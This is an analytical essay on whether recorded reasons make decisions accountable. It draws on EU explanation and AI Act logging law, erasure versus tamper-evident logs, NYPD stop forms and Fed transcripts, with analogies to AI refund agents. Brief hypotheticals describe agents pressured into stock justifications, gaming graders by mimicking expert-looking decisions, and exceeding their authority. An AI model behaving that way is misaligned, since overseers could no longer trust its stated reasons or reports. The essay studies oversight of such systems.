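The CJEU ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A company that sent a customer thousands of words of an agent's raw reasoning would probably fail for the same reason, even if every word was accurate. But a company can't use its system's complexity as an excuse for explaining nothing. The US consumer finance regulator took a similar position in guidance it has since withdrawn.

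The judgment suggests one kind of explanation that might work, which is to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is the staff-note test again, with the customer as its audience. It suits AI agents because a company can run it without understanding how the model works inside. Suppose a shop uses an agent to decide on applications for its store card. The agent's decisions vary a little from run to run, so the shop runs one refused application 20 times in each of three versions:

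| Version of the application | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| As the applicant submitted it | 19 |
| With an income €500 a month higher | 4 |
| With a different postcode | 5 |

The shop could truthfully tell her that she would probably have got the card with another €500 a month, without mentioning her postcode, which mattered about as much and which the shop might not want to discuss. The judgment gives her some protection, because the explanation must also let her understand which of her personal data the company used. But somebody still has to think of testing a different postcode to see whether it changes the result.

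The GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and the CJEU confirmed that this includes a profile the company has generated itself. A staff note calling a customer difficult is presumably her personal data too, as is a logged chain of thought that discusses her. A European customer could therefore discover the note even if the AI agent never mentioned it. The company could object that disclosure would harm other people's rights or its trade secrets, and it can't hand over reasoning that its supplier withholds from it. Staff may also write blander notes if they know customers can request them.

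### Scores and trade secrets

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a $400 refund might not qualify, although CK's case concerned only €10 a month.

The CJEU's 2023 ruling in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a case about a German credit agency, prevents a credit-rating firm from arguing that it merely calculates a score and that the phone company makes the decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. The same reasoning might apply to a shop where an employee formally signs every refusal but nearly always follows the agent's recommendation.

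Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that a country can't decide this in advance for every case. A company that wants to protect a secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted.

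CK may therefore never be able to check the explanation herself, but an authority or a court can compare it with the real calculation. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, OpenAI decided what the public could see of its agents' reasoning.

### What the AI Act requires companies to log

The AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and checking people's creditworthiness, and systems that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. The agent that decides on store cards would probably be high-risk, but the refund agent probably wouldn't.

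According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a page in its online edition of the Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The recorded events must help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Minimum contents are set only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must include at least the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

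*Article 19*, as published by activeMind.legal, requires providers, the companies that develop the system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, sets the same minimum for deployers, the companies that use the system. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

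Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people who believe a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects and be based on the output of a system listed in Annex III. Unlike the GDPR right, this right also covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

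None of these four articles mentions a model's stated reasons, its chain of thought, hash chains or any other protection against tampering. Article 86 comes closest because it requires the deployer to give an explanation, but it doesn't require anyone to store what the model wrote. A deployer could base its explanation on reruns like those in the table without consulting the agent's own account.

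A regulator could still argue that reasoning is sometimes an event worth recording. For example, if an agent writes that it is about to exceed its authority, that statement is relevant to spotting a risk. Future technical standards might also require reasoning to be logged. But a company that logged only its agent's inputs, tool calls and decisions would have a good case that it had complied.

Vendors' pages make the logging duty look broader than it is. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12* presents recording "every inference step" in "immutable audit traces" as the way to comply with the article. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, the documentation of a logging tool, gives the retention period as six months, or ten years for high-risk systems. That can't be right, because the six-month rule itself applies to high-risk systems. The ten years presumably come from Article 18,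 which covers technical documentation about the system. These tools may well be useful, but a company that buys one to keep ten years of reasoning would go far beyond the logging duty and might break the GDPR.

### When the duties begin

The logging duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The omnibus took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

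| Article | Who has the duty | Annex III uses | Regulated products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12: ability to record events | Provider | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| 19: keeping the logs | Provider | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| 26: keeping the logs | Deployer | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| 86: explaining decisions | Deployer | August 2, 2026 | Not covered |

The starting date for Article 86 is open to dispute. The amendment postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so the general starting date of August 2026 still applies to it. But one of the postponed sections contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet.

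A transitional rule gives it a second argument. If a high-risk system was on the market before the third chapter's rules apply, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly after that date. For credit and hiring systems, the date is presumably December 2, 2027. Every system in use today entered the market before then, so on a literal reading nobody can rely on Article 86 yet. A court might read the rule differently, since it would be odd for a right to take effect 16 months before anyone could use it. In the meantime, people refused credit by software can still rely on the GDPR.

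Under the transitional rule, a bank could keep using an old credit system for years after 2027 without having to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, as long as it didn't redesign the system. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

The GDPR requires companies to delete or anonymize personal data once they no longer need it. People can also ask companies to erase their data or correct mistakes in it. A log that nobody can alter unnoticed makes these duties harder to meet. If the shop deletes a refused customer's record from an anchored hash chain, the log fails the same checks it would fail after tampering, so an auditor can't tell a lawful erasure from a cover-up.

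The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed this conflict in July in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The guidelines apply most directly to chains that several organisations share, such as the public blockchains that hold the hashes of some agent logs. Parts of the guidelines don't cover a chain that one company runs for itself, but the GDPR does, and the EDPB suggests that its technical advice could help there too.

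The usual solution is to keep the readable text out of the chain. A company can do this in three ways:

| Method | What stays in the chain | What the company destroys | How someone might still recover or recognise the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salted hash | A fingerprint of the text combined with a long random string, the salt | The text and the salt | The salt has leaked, or someone breaks the hash function |
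| Encryption | The text in unreadable form | The key | The key has leaked, or someone breaks the encryption |
| Commitment | A number that could stand for any text | The text and a secret random number | Copies of them survive elsewhere |

The salt stops people from identifying a stock reason by fingerprinting every candidate. With a secret salt of 128 random bits, they would have to try each candidate with about 3.4 × 10^38 possible salts.

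A commitment protects the text even against someone with unlimited computing power. Suppose the shop numbers its reasons, with 1 for the 30-day limit and 2 for the staff note. It picks a secret random number and stores the remainder after dividing by 23:

`remainder of (2^reason × 3^secret) / 23`

Reason 1 with the secret number 2 gives 2 × 9 = 18. Reason 2 with the secret number 6 gives 4 × 729 = 2,916, which also leaves 18. Someone who sees only the 18 can't tell which reason the shop recorded, and nobody can once the shop has destroyed the secret number.

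The drawback is that the shop could cheat by recording reason 2 and later claiming it was reason 1. Real systems prevent this by using numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes finding a second match impractical. A large quantum computer could find one in this particular scheme. The commitment would then no longer prove what the shop had recorded, but it would still protect the customer's privacy.

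### Do hashing and encryption satisfy the GDPR?

The EDPB accepts that these methods reduce the risk, but doesn't treat any of them as enough on its own. Encrypted data and hashes remain personal data, so the GDPR still applies to them. Plain, unsalted hashes generally give too little protection on a public blockchain. Destroying a key makes the text unreadable only until someone breaks the encryption, which the EDPB expects to happen eventually if the chain lasts indefinitely. The EDPB is least qualified about commitments, saying that if the company uses a perfectly hiding one and deletes the data behind it, what remains on the chain is useless.

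The guidelines are not entirely consistent. One passage recommends a keyed hash, which is similar to a salted one, for companies that must put something on a chain, while another advises against recording hashed data there at all because it is so difficult to erase. In *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the law firm Slaughter and May also complains that the guidelines miss a chance to clarify when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous, which a company with a hash-chained log needs to know.

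The EDPB is much clearer on permanence. A company can't use technical impossibility as an excuse for not deleting data, because it chose the technology. It may keep data for as long as the blockchain exists only if it shows that it needs the data for that long. If it doesn't need a blockchain's strong protection against changes, the EDPB recommends using something else. Mistakes are sometimes easier to handle, because a later record can cancel an earlier one without removing it.

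A European company can therefore keep lasting proof that a record existed, but usually has to delete the reason itself eventually. The AI Act's six-month retention period is a minimum. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* calls it a "legal baseline", although the Act lets data protection law override it. Other laws can require much longer retention. For example, banks must keep identity and transaction data for at least five years after a customer leaves, to help investigators trace laundered money.

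Keeping records for six months may be too short for accountability. More than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the CJEU's judgment, and her expert wanted a year's worth of other people's scores. A company that deleted everything after six months would have had little left to compare. The right to erasure has an exception for data needed for a legal claim, but that helps only if the dispute starts before the company deletes it. A company could also delete awkward reasoning promptly and cite the GDPR as the reason.

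A shop could avoid some of this by testing a sample of refusals before deleting them and then keeping only the totals. A total such as "Removing the staff note changed 12 of 200 refusals" identifies no customer, so the shop could keep it indefinitely.

### Accountability or formal compliance

Supporters of a right to explanation see it as the first step towards challenging a decision. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, argues that people can't contest an unfair or mistaken decision without knowing why a company made it. *Enlightenment 4.0*, a manual for businesses on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), makes a similar point about claiming compensation and going to court.

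An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that the new right in Article 86 may have limited effect because it covers only high-risk systems and is overshadowed by the GDPR's older right. Companies may also learn to produce explanations that satisfy the law but tell people little.

CK's case is good evidence for both sides. Without the right, she could not have made the firm explain itself, and no court would have noticed that its explanation contradicted the refusal. But it took a complaint, two rounds of litigation and a case before the EU's highest court, and few people would go that far over €10 a month. The firm also nearly succeeded with a token explanation, since the City of Vienna accepted "equal weighting" as sufficient.

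Supporters should also worry about how the error came to light. The firm sent CK a good score after its assessment had cost her a contract, an obvious mismatch. If it had sent her a bad score with the same vague sentence about equal weighting, the explanation could have been just as false but would have looked plausible. An agent that writes fluent reasons for its refusals will rarely contradict itself so obviously.

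Much therefore depends on whether an authority checks explanations that look plausible. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces some of the AI Act, has strong powers to do this for the systems it supervises. It can demand access to a system, question staff, order a company to preserve data and fine it for misleading answers. These powers make the Office close to what Bovens means by a forum, and an order to preserve data could cover an agent's reasoning even though the logging articles don't mention it. For other systems, people will depend on national authorities, whose willingness to check an explanation may vary as much as it did in Austria.

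## Reasons recorded by New York police for stopping people

New York police officers who stop someone on suspicion of a crime have to record their reasons on a form, and the police department publishes the data. Officers recorded more than four million stops between 2004 and 2012. Most of the reasons look plausible individually, so the forms are a good way to test whether readers can learn anything from a large archive of reasons that they can't learn from a single one.

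### The form and its tick-boxes

In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court ruled that officers may briefly detain someone if they can point to specific facts that make it reasonable to suspect a crime. In New York, officers recorded those facts on a form called the UF-250.

*Following the Script* (Fagan and Geller, 2015) describes how the form got its tick-boxes. Officers had previously written a short narrative. In 2003 the city settled *Daniels v. City of New York*, a lawsuit over unlawful stops, and the two sides together chose a list of reasons that courts would accept. The front of the form offered nine reasons and "other", and the back offered ten "additional circumstances". Officers could tick as many boxes as they liked. Ticking between one and six allows 60,459 combinations, so officers could record many differences between stops.

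In practice, officers relied heavily on a few boxes:

| Reason | Share of stops, 2004–2012 |
|---|---|
| The area has a high crime rate | 56.0% |
| The time of day matches reports of crime | 36.9% |
| The person seemed to be "casing" a victim or place | 28.8% |
| The person changed direction on seeing an officer | 24.0% |
| The person fits a description | 17.0% |
| The person has a suspicious bulge | 8.9% |

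In 54.9% of stops, officers also ticked at least one of three boxes for evasive behaviour: "furtive movements", evasive answers and changes of direction.

Officers filled in the form after the stop, when they already knew whether they had found anything.

### How the reasons became scripts

Fagan and Geller looked for signs that officers were ticking boxes out of habit. (Fagan had analysed the same data as an expert witness for people suing the city.) The average number of ticks per stop rose from 3.0 in 2004 to 3.8 in 2012, and the share of stops with five or more ticks rose from 16.5% to 29.5%. Use of the evasive-behaviour boxes grew especially fast, from about 40% of stops to over 60% in 2011, while use of "other", which required the officer to write something by hand, fell from nearly 30% to just under 20%. The extra ticks could mean that officers were describing each stop more carefully,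 but these last two changes count against that.

"Furtive movements" can cover almost anything. In one secretly recorded stop, a young man named Alvin Cruz asked why officers had stopped him, and one answered, "Cause you keep looking back at us." Cruz said officers had stopped him many times before and he was afraid of them. Looking back at the police may be a sign of guilt, but an innocent person who had often been stopped and was afraid of them would do it too.

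The most convincing test is of the "high crime" box. Fagan and Geller sorted the city's precincts into five groups by crime rate and found that officers in the safest fifth ticked the box almost exactly as often as officers in the most dangerous fifth. The result was similar for much smaller areas, so a few bad streets in safe precincts don't explain it. Such even rates would be a strange coincidence even if the box refers to the type of crime under investigation, such as car theft, which can be common in a safe precinct.

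How much a tick should change a reader's mind about the area depends on a ratio:

`chance of a tick in a dangerous area / chance of a tick in a safe area`

If the ratio is 3, a tick triples the odds that the area is dangerous. Here the ratio was about 1, so a tick barely changed those odds.

Fagan and Geller's other main test is weaker. They predicted how many stops each precinct made for each type of suspected crime, using local crime, population, racial makeup, wealth and number of police. Then they added how often officers had ticked each reason. In five of the seven models, adding the reasons explained at most ten percentage points more of the variation, which they take as evidence that the reasons were not specific to the case. But accurate reasons might also add little if they reflected local crime that the model already included. The reasons helped most with trespass and drug stops.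 For drug stops, the useful boxes were the crime location and "drug transaction", but ticking "drug transaction" mostly restates the suspicion.

Fagan and Geller suspect that officers learned from each other which phrases would satisfy supervisors and courts. They didn't observe this directly, but officers had a motive. Many said their superiors punished them for making too few stops, so they needed acceptable reasons for the stops they made under that pressure. An AI agent scored on how quickly it closes refund requests is under similar pressure.

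### The forms in court

The forms became central evidence in the class action *Floyd v. City of New York*, in which Scheindlin (2013) ruled that the police had violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches and seizures and the guarantee of equal protection. The data covered 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012. Police took no further action after about nine in ten of them. More than half of the stops led to a frisk, but officers found a gun in only 0.15% of all stops.

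Fagan's analysis for the plaintiffs also classified the stops by the reasons officers had ticked. It counted "furtive movements" together with "high crime area" as enough for reasonable suspicion, but not "furtive movements" alone. On this basis, about 200,000 stops, or roughly one in twenty, lacked reasonable suspicion.

This method assumes the forms are accurate. An officer could make a stop look lawful by ticking a second box, and officers were ticking more boxes every year. Judge Scheindlin thought the true number of unjustified stops was higher because, as Prison Legal News reports, the forms were subjective, boxes such as "furtive movements" were vague, and officers hadn't completed a form for every stop. A regulator who checks an agent's log only for acceptable reasons would have the same problem.

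### Matching reasons to results

Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice*, used the forms in a way that doesn't require believing them. They selected about 760,000 stops from 2008 to 2012 in which officers said they suspected someone of illegally carrying a weapon. These stops have a clear result, because the officer either found a weapon or didn't. (Most of the weapons were knives, and about one in eight was a gun.)

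A statistical model trained on the stops from 2009 and 2010 estimated the chance of finding a weapon in each of 288,158 stops from 2011 and 2012. It used the reasons officers had ticked, the time and place, the person's description, and how often nearby stops had turned up weapons the year before. Given one stop that had found a weapon and one that hadn't, the model gave the first a higher chance 83% of the time.

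Officers found a weapon in 3% of these stops. For 43% of the stops, the model estimated the chance of finding one at below 1%. Officers could have found half of the weapons by making only the 6% of stops with the highest estimated chances.

The low-yield stops fell mainly on Black and Hispanic people:

| Person stopped | Stops that found a weapon | Stops with less than a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
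| Black | 2.5% | 49% |
| Hispanic | 3.6% | 34% |
| White | 11% | 19% |

Much of this gap arose because officers stopped people on weaker grounds in high-crime areas, especially in public housing, where many residents are Black or Hispanic. But the researchers also used the model to estimate the rate for white people in the same circumstances as the Black people stopped. It was 3.8%, still well above 2.5%, although no officer gave race as a reason on the forms.

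Goel and colleagues also tested which reasons were useful. In a simpler model with only reasons and locations, 13 of the 18 specific reasons had no weight at all, including "furtive movements". This partly reflects a rule that no reason could count against finding a weapon. Without the rule, several reasons actually lowered the estimated chance. After rounding, only three reasons remained:

`score = 3 × suspicious object + 1 × suspicious bulge + 1 × sights and sounds of crime`

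An officer would make a stop only if the score passed a threshold set for the area. Under this simple rule, officers would have found half the weapons with 8% of the stops.

Officers filled in the forms after the stops, which may have skewed these results. An officer who has just found a knife is more likely to remember having seen a suspicious object. That would make the ticked box look more predictive than the officer's suspicion was, and stops without the tick look less likely to find a weapon than they seemed beforehand. The 43% could therefore be too high, although the overall rate of 3% doesn't depend on the ticked reasons.

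The police could also object that stops have other purposes, such as deterring people from carrying weapons. Goel and colleagues reply that the officers gave suspicion of a weapon as their reason. If the officers made the stops to be visible in the neighbourhood, the stated reason was false.

### One reason and a thousand

A single stop that finds nothing is poor evidence that the officer's reason was bad. Even if a reason gives a 5% chance of finding a weapon, the officer will find nothing 95% of the time. The forms from many stops made for the same reason can show whether it is weak. If the chance were really 5%, 1,000 stops would turn up about 50 weapons and almost never as few as eight, so finding only eight would be strong evidence that the chance is lower.

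This helps to hold a police department to account, but it does less for the person who was stopped. Cruz couldn't use the statistics to prove that his own stop was unjustified. In a separate paper, Goel, Perelman and Shroff argue that the law should treat such stops as programmes, not isolated events, and that judges need to become more comfortable with statistical proof of discrimination.

The method also requires a result to compare with the reason. If a shop's agent refused refunds for "suspected fraud", the shop could investigate a random sample of those refusals and count how many of the requests were fraudulent. It couldn't check "past the 30-day limit" this way, because no later result would show that reason to be wrong. To check those refusals, the shop would still need to rerun the requests without the staff note.

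Tick-boxes made the officers' reasons easy to count. A company that logs its agent's reasons in free text would first have to sort them into categories, probably with another model, and the sorting would introduce more errors.

### When supervisors began reading the reasons

On March 5, 2013, shortly before the *Floyd* trial, the police department's chief of patrol, James Hall, ordered officers to photocopy their notes on each stop and hand the copies to a supervisor after every shift. Officers already had to record the details in their notebooks but hadn't had to submit those notes with the forms, so the order's main effect was that someone would regularly read them.

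Mummolo (2018), in *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, examined whether this changed the stops themselves. The study covers about 830,000 weapon stops from 2008 to 2015 and looks for a sudden jump on the day of the order:

`chance of finding a weapon = baseline + jump × (0 before the order, 1 after) + gradual trend`

Crime and staffing change gradually, so they shouldn't cause a jump on one particular day. Officers probably didn't expect the order. The plaintiffs' lawyers had asked the court for written justifications only the day before, although Hall testified that the timing was a coincidence.

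Before the order, officers found a weapon in about 3.5% of weapon stops. The rate then jumped by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on how Mummolo modelled the trend. The number of weapon stops dropped by as many as 120 a day, though the drop was much smaller in some versions of the analysis. The number of stops in which officers found a weapon didn't detectably change at that point.

Officers seem mainly to have given up stops that would have found nothing. If they make 200 stops a day and find seven weapons, 3.5% of their stops find one. If they drop 80 of the stops that find nothing, the share rises to 5.8%, although they still find seven weapons.

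Mummolo also interviewed six officers. One remembered thinking after the order, "They're really watching us now." Several said the order made them expect punishment for bad stops, so they avoided stopping people unless they saw something highly incriminating.

The data come from the officers themselves, so Mummolo checked whether they had changed their records and not their behaviour:

| Other explanation | What it would predict | What Mummolo found |
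|---|---|---|
| Officers were simply making fewer stops | The success rate would also have risen when stops fell sharply in 2012 | It stayed about the same |
| Officers relabelled failed weapon stops as stops for other crimes | More stops for other crimes, with weapons turning up less often | Stops fell in every category, and the weapon rate in the others hardly changed |
| Officers stopped reporting failed stops | A smaller jump among uniformed officers, because people can identify them and complain | Nearly the same jump |

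The last explanation is the hardest to rule out. For underreporting alone to raise the success rate from 3.5% to 4.5%, officers would have had to leave out about 23% of their unsuccessful stops, and about 61% to raise it to 8.5%. It seems unlikely that they began doing this overnight, especially while in uniform, but nobody had camera footage to compare with the forms.

The study also can't establish how long the effect lasted. The success rate kept rising through 2015, but by then the city had lost *Floyd* and elected a new mayor. Officers also found fewer weapons in later years, and Mummolo can't rule out that the order contributed. Homicides did not detectably rise after the order. Some results suggested that stops improved more in whiter neighbourhoods, and nothing indicated that the racial gap had closed.

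Still, this is better evidence for recording reasons than anything in the tick-boxes. Having to justify stops to a superior probably led officers to make fewer pointless ones, but the written justifications weren't necessarily true. An officer could skip a weak stop because it would be hard to defend, and still write a stock phrase about the next one.

### Stops with no form

Officers reported more than 685,000 stops in 2011. By 2017 the number had fallen 98%, to 11,629, according to the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2019). A police spokesperson told the New York Amsterdam News (2026) that there were fewer than 30,000 stops in 2025. These figures exclude stops that officers didn't report.

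After *Floyd*, the court appointed an independent monitor and ordered the police to introduce body-worn cameras, which made it possible to look for missing forms. For *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), by CUNY ISLG, an institute at the City University of New York, retired judges watched footage from two months in 2022. Two judges had to agree before an encounter counted as an unreported stop. In encounters that officers had labelled or reported as stops, they had filed no form for 23% of the people stopped.

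The judges also found unreported stops in 3% of the encounters that officers had labelled as minor. Officers recorded about 200,000 such encounters in the two months, so if the sample was representative, about 6,000 of them included an unreported stop.

The current monitor, Mylan Denerstein, has continued these checks. Denerstein (2026), in *Monitor's Thirty-Second Report*, gives the share of stops without a form in each quarter:

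| | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 44% | 37% | 47% | 27% |
| 2025 | 31% | 27% | 29% | 18% |

The samples are small. The latest figure comes from seven missing forms among 38 stops, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 33%. The audit also can't count stops in which officers left their cameras off. *NYPD is underreporting stop-and-frisks, says monitor* (Lau, 2026) reports that in October the monitor put the number of unreported stops in 2025 at almost 10,000. Officers reported fewer than 30,000 stops, so at least a quarter went unrecorded.

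In the CUNY study, the judges considered 71% of unreported stops and 72% of reported ones constitutional, which doesn't suggest that officers mostly left out the stops they couldn't justify. Some officers may have wanted to avoid paperwork, or not realised that an encounter legally counted as a stop. Whatever the cause, missing forms distort any analysis of the archive and leave reviewers without the officer's reason for the stop.

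The judges found the gaps by comparing the forms with a separate recording. Making the forms tamper-evident wouldn't have exposed them. A company can make a similar comparison for its agents by checking that every refusal in the payment system has a matching entry in the log of reasons.

### Supervisors who approve almost everything

The monitor also compared how different reviewers judged reported stops in the last quarter of 2025:

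| Reviewer | Stops judged unlawful | Frisks judged unlawful | Searches judged unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent monitor | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| The police department's audit section | 6% | 11% | 15% |
| The officers' direct supervisors | 2% | 8% | 8% |

The CUNY study had found the same problem in 2022. Supervisors identified 11 of 1,178 stops as lacking reasonable suspicion, while the retired judges identified 117.

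Direct supervisors may share their officers' view of what looks suspicious, and some may not want to create trouble for their own unit. The department's auditors, who work less closely with the officers, came closer to the monitor's figures. But the New York Amsterdam News reports that the department violated court orders by failing to audit stops by its Community Response Teams between 2023 and March 2026.

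Hall's order seems to have worked because officers believed that supervisors would read their reasons critically. Officers have little reason to keep believing this when supervisors approve 98% of stops.

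## Federal Reserve meetings after transcripts became public

Meetings at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, allow a comparison between what officials say when they expect privacy and what they say when they expect publication. New York police stop forms don't allow this comparison, because officers knew that superiors could read their reasons. Until 1993, members of the Fed's interest-rate committee believed that the public would never read what they said in meetings. Then they learned that transcripts existed and that the Fed would publish them, and they continued to hold the same kind of meeting.

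### The transcripts that staff kept

The Federal Open Market Committee meets eight times a year to set short-term interest rates. Seven governors, based in Washington, and the presidents of 12 regional banks take part in the discussion, but only 12 of the 19 vote. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members thought the recordings were erased afterward. Staff did record over the tapes, but they first typed up a nearly verbatim transcript and kept a copy.

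According to *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017), most committee members learned of the transcripts while preparing for a hearing in October 1993, when Henry Gonzalez, a member of Congress, was pressing the Fed to be more open. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts with a five-year delay. It took longer to commit to releasing future ones, but members could expect it to.

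Five-year-old remarks are unlikely to move financial markets. If publication changed what members said, it probably did so because they cared about their reputations.

### Less disagreement with the chairman

The Fed had always published members' votes, which made the committee look more united than it was. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared the votes with the discussions from 1989 to 1997. According to figures Meade later corrected, voting members disagreed aloud with Greenspan's interest-rate proposal 11.8% of the time and with his proposal on the likely direction of future policy 19.1% of the time, but they cast dissenting votes only 7.5% of the time. Members may have thought small differences weren't worth a formal dissent, or wanted to support a chairman who had to defend the decision in Congress. Meade cites a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent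 rate was 40% in private votes and 9% in official decisions.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, examined whether publishing the discussions narrowed what members would say at Federal Reserve meetings. For meetings from 1989 to 1997, they recorded whether each member agreed with the interest rate Greenspan proposed. Members were less likely to disagree aloud after 1993, even when the researchers accounted for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts.

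Votes had always been public, so publishing transcripts shouldn't have affected them, and Meade and Stasavage found that it didn't. But members became less likely to argue against a proposal and then vote for it.

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) estimates the drop in disagreement over a longer period, 1970 to 2008. It counts a disagreement when a member's preferred rate differed from the chair's by at least a quarter of a percentage point. Before transcripts became public, governors disagreed 29% of the time. Afterwards, allowing for economic conditions, the rate was about 10 percentage points lower for governors and 4 points lower for regional presidents.

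Meade and Stasavage think publicity hindered free debate and may have let Greenspan's views dominate. But less disagreement doesn't prove that members were hiding their opinions. They might have agreed more often because they had prepared better and read the same data.

### How watching an expert can backfire

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) shows how an expert who wants to look competent can ignore her own evidence. Suppose, for example, that she forecasts recessions, and the chance of a recession is 50%. She is equally likely to be a good or a bad forecaster, and doesn't know which. A good forecaster's evidence always reveals a coming recession, but gives a false alarm half the time when none is coming. A bad forecaster's evidence is no better than a coin toss.

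If her boss learns only whether she was right, she does best by following her evidence. A good forecaster is then right 75% of the time and a bad one 50%, so on average:

`(75% + 50%) / 2 = 62.5%`

Now suppose the boss also sees what she forecast, and assumes that she followed her evidence:

| Her forecast | What happens | Chance that she is good, in the boss's view |
|---|---|---|
| Recession | Recession | 67% |
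| Recession | No recession | 50% |
| No recession | Recession | 0% |
| No recession | No recession | 50% |

Forecasting a recession makes her look at least as good as not forecasting one, whatever happens. She therefore forecasts one every time, and is right only half the time. Once the boss realises this, her forecasts also stop revealing anything about her ability.

This happens because good forecasters in the example differ from bad ones almost entirely in how well they spot recessions. If good forecasters gave false alarms no more than 25% of the time, she would do best to follow her evidence even with the boss watching, and the boss would learn more by seeing her forecasts. She is also less tempted to ignore her evidence if the boss is more likely to learn the outcome. Prat therefore expects organisations to keep decisions secret until people can judge the results, which the Fed's five-year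 delay mostly allows.

Fox and Van Weelden point out in *Costly transparency* that showing outcomes can also do harm if some mistakes do more damage than others. An engineer judged only on being right might keep open a bridge with a 30% chance of collapse, because it will probably stand.

Training can give an AI agent incentives like those a career gives a person. If a grader rewards a fraud-checking agent for making the decisions people expect from an expert, the agent has the same incentives as the forecaster. Scoring the agent on whether the requests turned out to be fraudulent avoids this, as long as the score weights missed fraud and false accusations by the harm they do.

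### Turning speech into measurements

Prat, Hansen and McMahon later looked for two effects of publicity: discipline, meaning that members prepare better because outsiders will judge them, and conformity, meaning that they avoid standing out. Counting disagreements can reveal conformity but not discipline.

"Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC" separates two parts of each meeting. In the economic discussion, members present views they have prepared over several weeks, so discipline should be easiest to see there. In the policy discussion, they respond to the chairman's proposal, which gives them something to conform to.

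To measure what members talked about, the researchers used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It treats each topic as a list of words with probabilities, and each speech as a mixture of topics:

`chance of a word = sum over topics of (topic's share of the speech × word's chance within that topic)`

Suppose a speech is 70% about inflation and 30% about trade. If "price" makes up 5% of the words in the inflation topic and 1% in the trade topic, its chance of being the next word is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 1%, or 3.8%. The program finds the topics and shares that best fit the words in 26,645 statements. The researchers had it find 40 topics, which kept them easy to interpret.

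They then used Meade's record of disagreements to find the topics that best predicted a member's position on interest rates. From these topics they calculated how narrow each member's contribution was, how closely it resembled the committee's average, and how likely someone with that mixture of topics was to agree with Greenspan. They also counted words, statements, questions and numbers.

### Why newcomers have more to prove

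The researchers first compared the four years before the change with the four years after, using only the 19 members in office when it happened:

| Average per member | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% | +30% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −16% |
| Questions | No clear change | −29% |
| Numbers mentioned | +53% | +45% |

Members gave longer speeches with more figures, and had less back-and-forth about policy. But some of this may have had other causes. After 1993 the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts, which could have removed short interjections. The economy had also changed, and new academic work was making discussions of monetary policy more technical everywhere.

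To separate publicity from these causes, Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans. Outsiders know little about a newcomer, so a few good or bad meetings can change their opinion of her. Someone with 20 years at the Fed has a reputation that is much harder to change. If concern for reputation explains the effects, newcomers should therefore react more strongly. Anything that affects all members equally at a particular meeting drops out of the comparison:

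`newcomer effect = (change among newcomers − change among veterans) / average before the change`

The researchers calculated this for a gap of 20 years' experience, including years spent working at the Fed before joining the committee:

| Measure | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Share of time on data topics | +24% | No clear difference |
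| Separate statements | No clear difference | −34% |
| Questions | No clear difference | −52% |
| Concentration on a few topics | No clear difference | +9% |
| Similarity to the committee's average | −1% to −7% | +5.5% on one of three measures |
| Predicted chance of not disagreeing | Not measured | +3.5% |

After transcripts became public, newcomers brought more data and a wider range of topics to the economic discussion than veterans did. In the policy discussion, they spoke up less often and kept to fewer topics. Publicity seems to have made newcomers both better prepared and more cautious.

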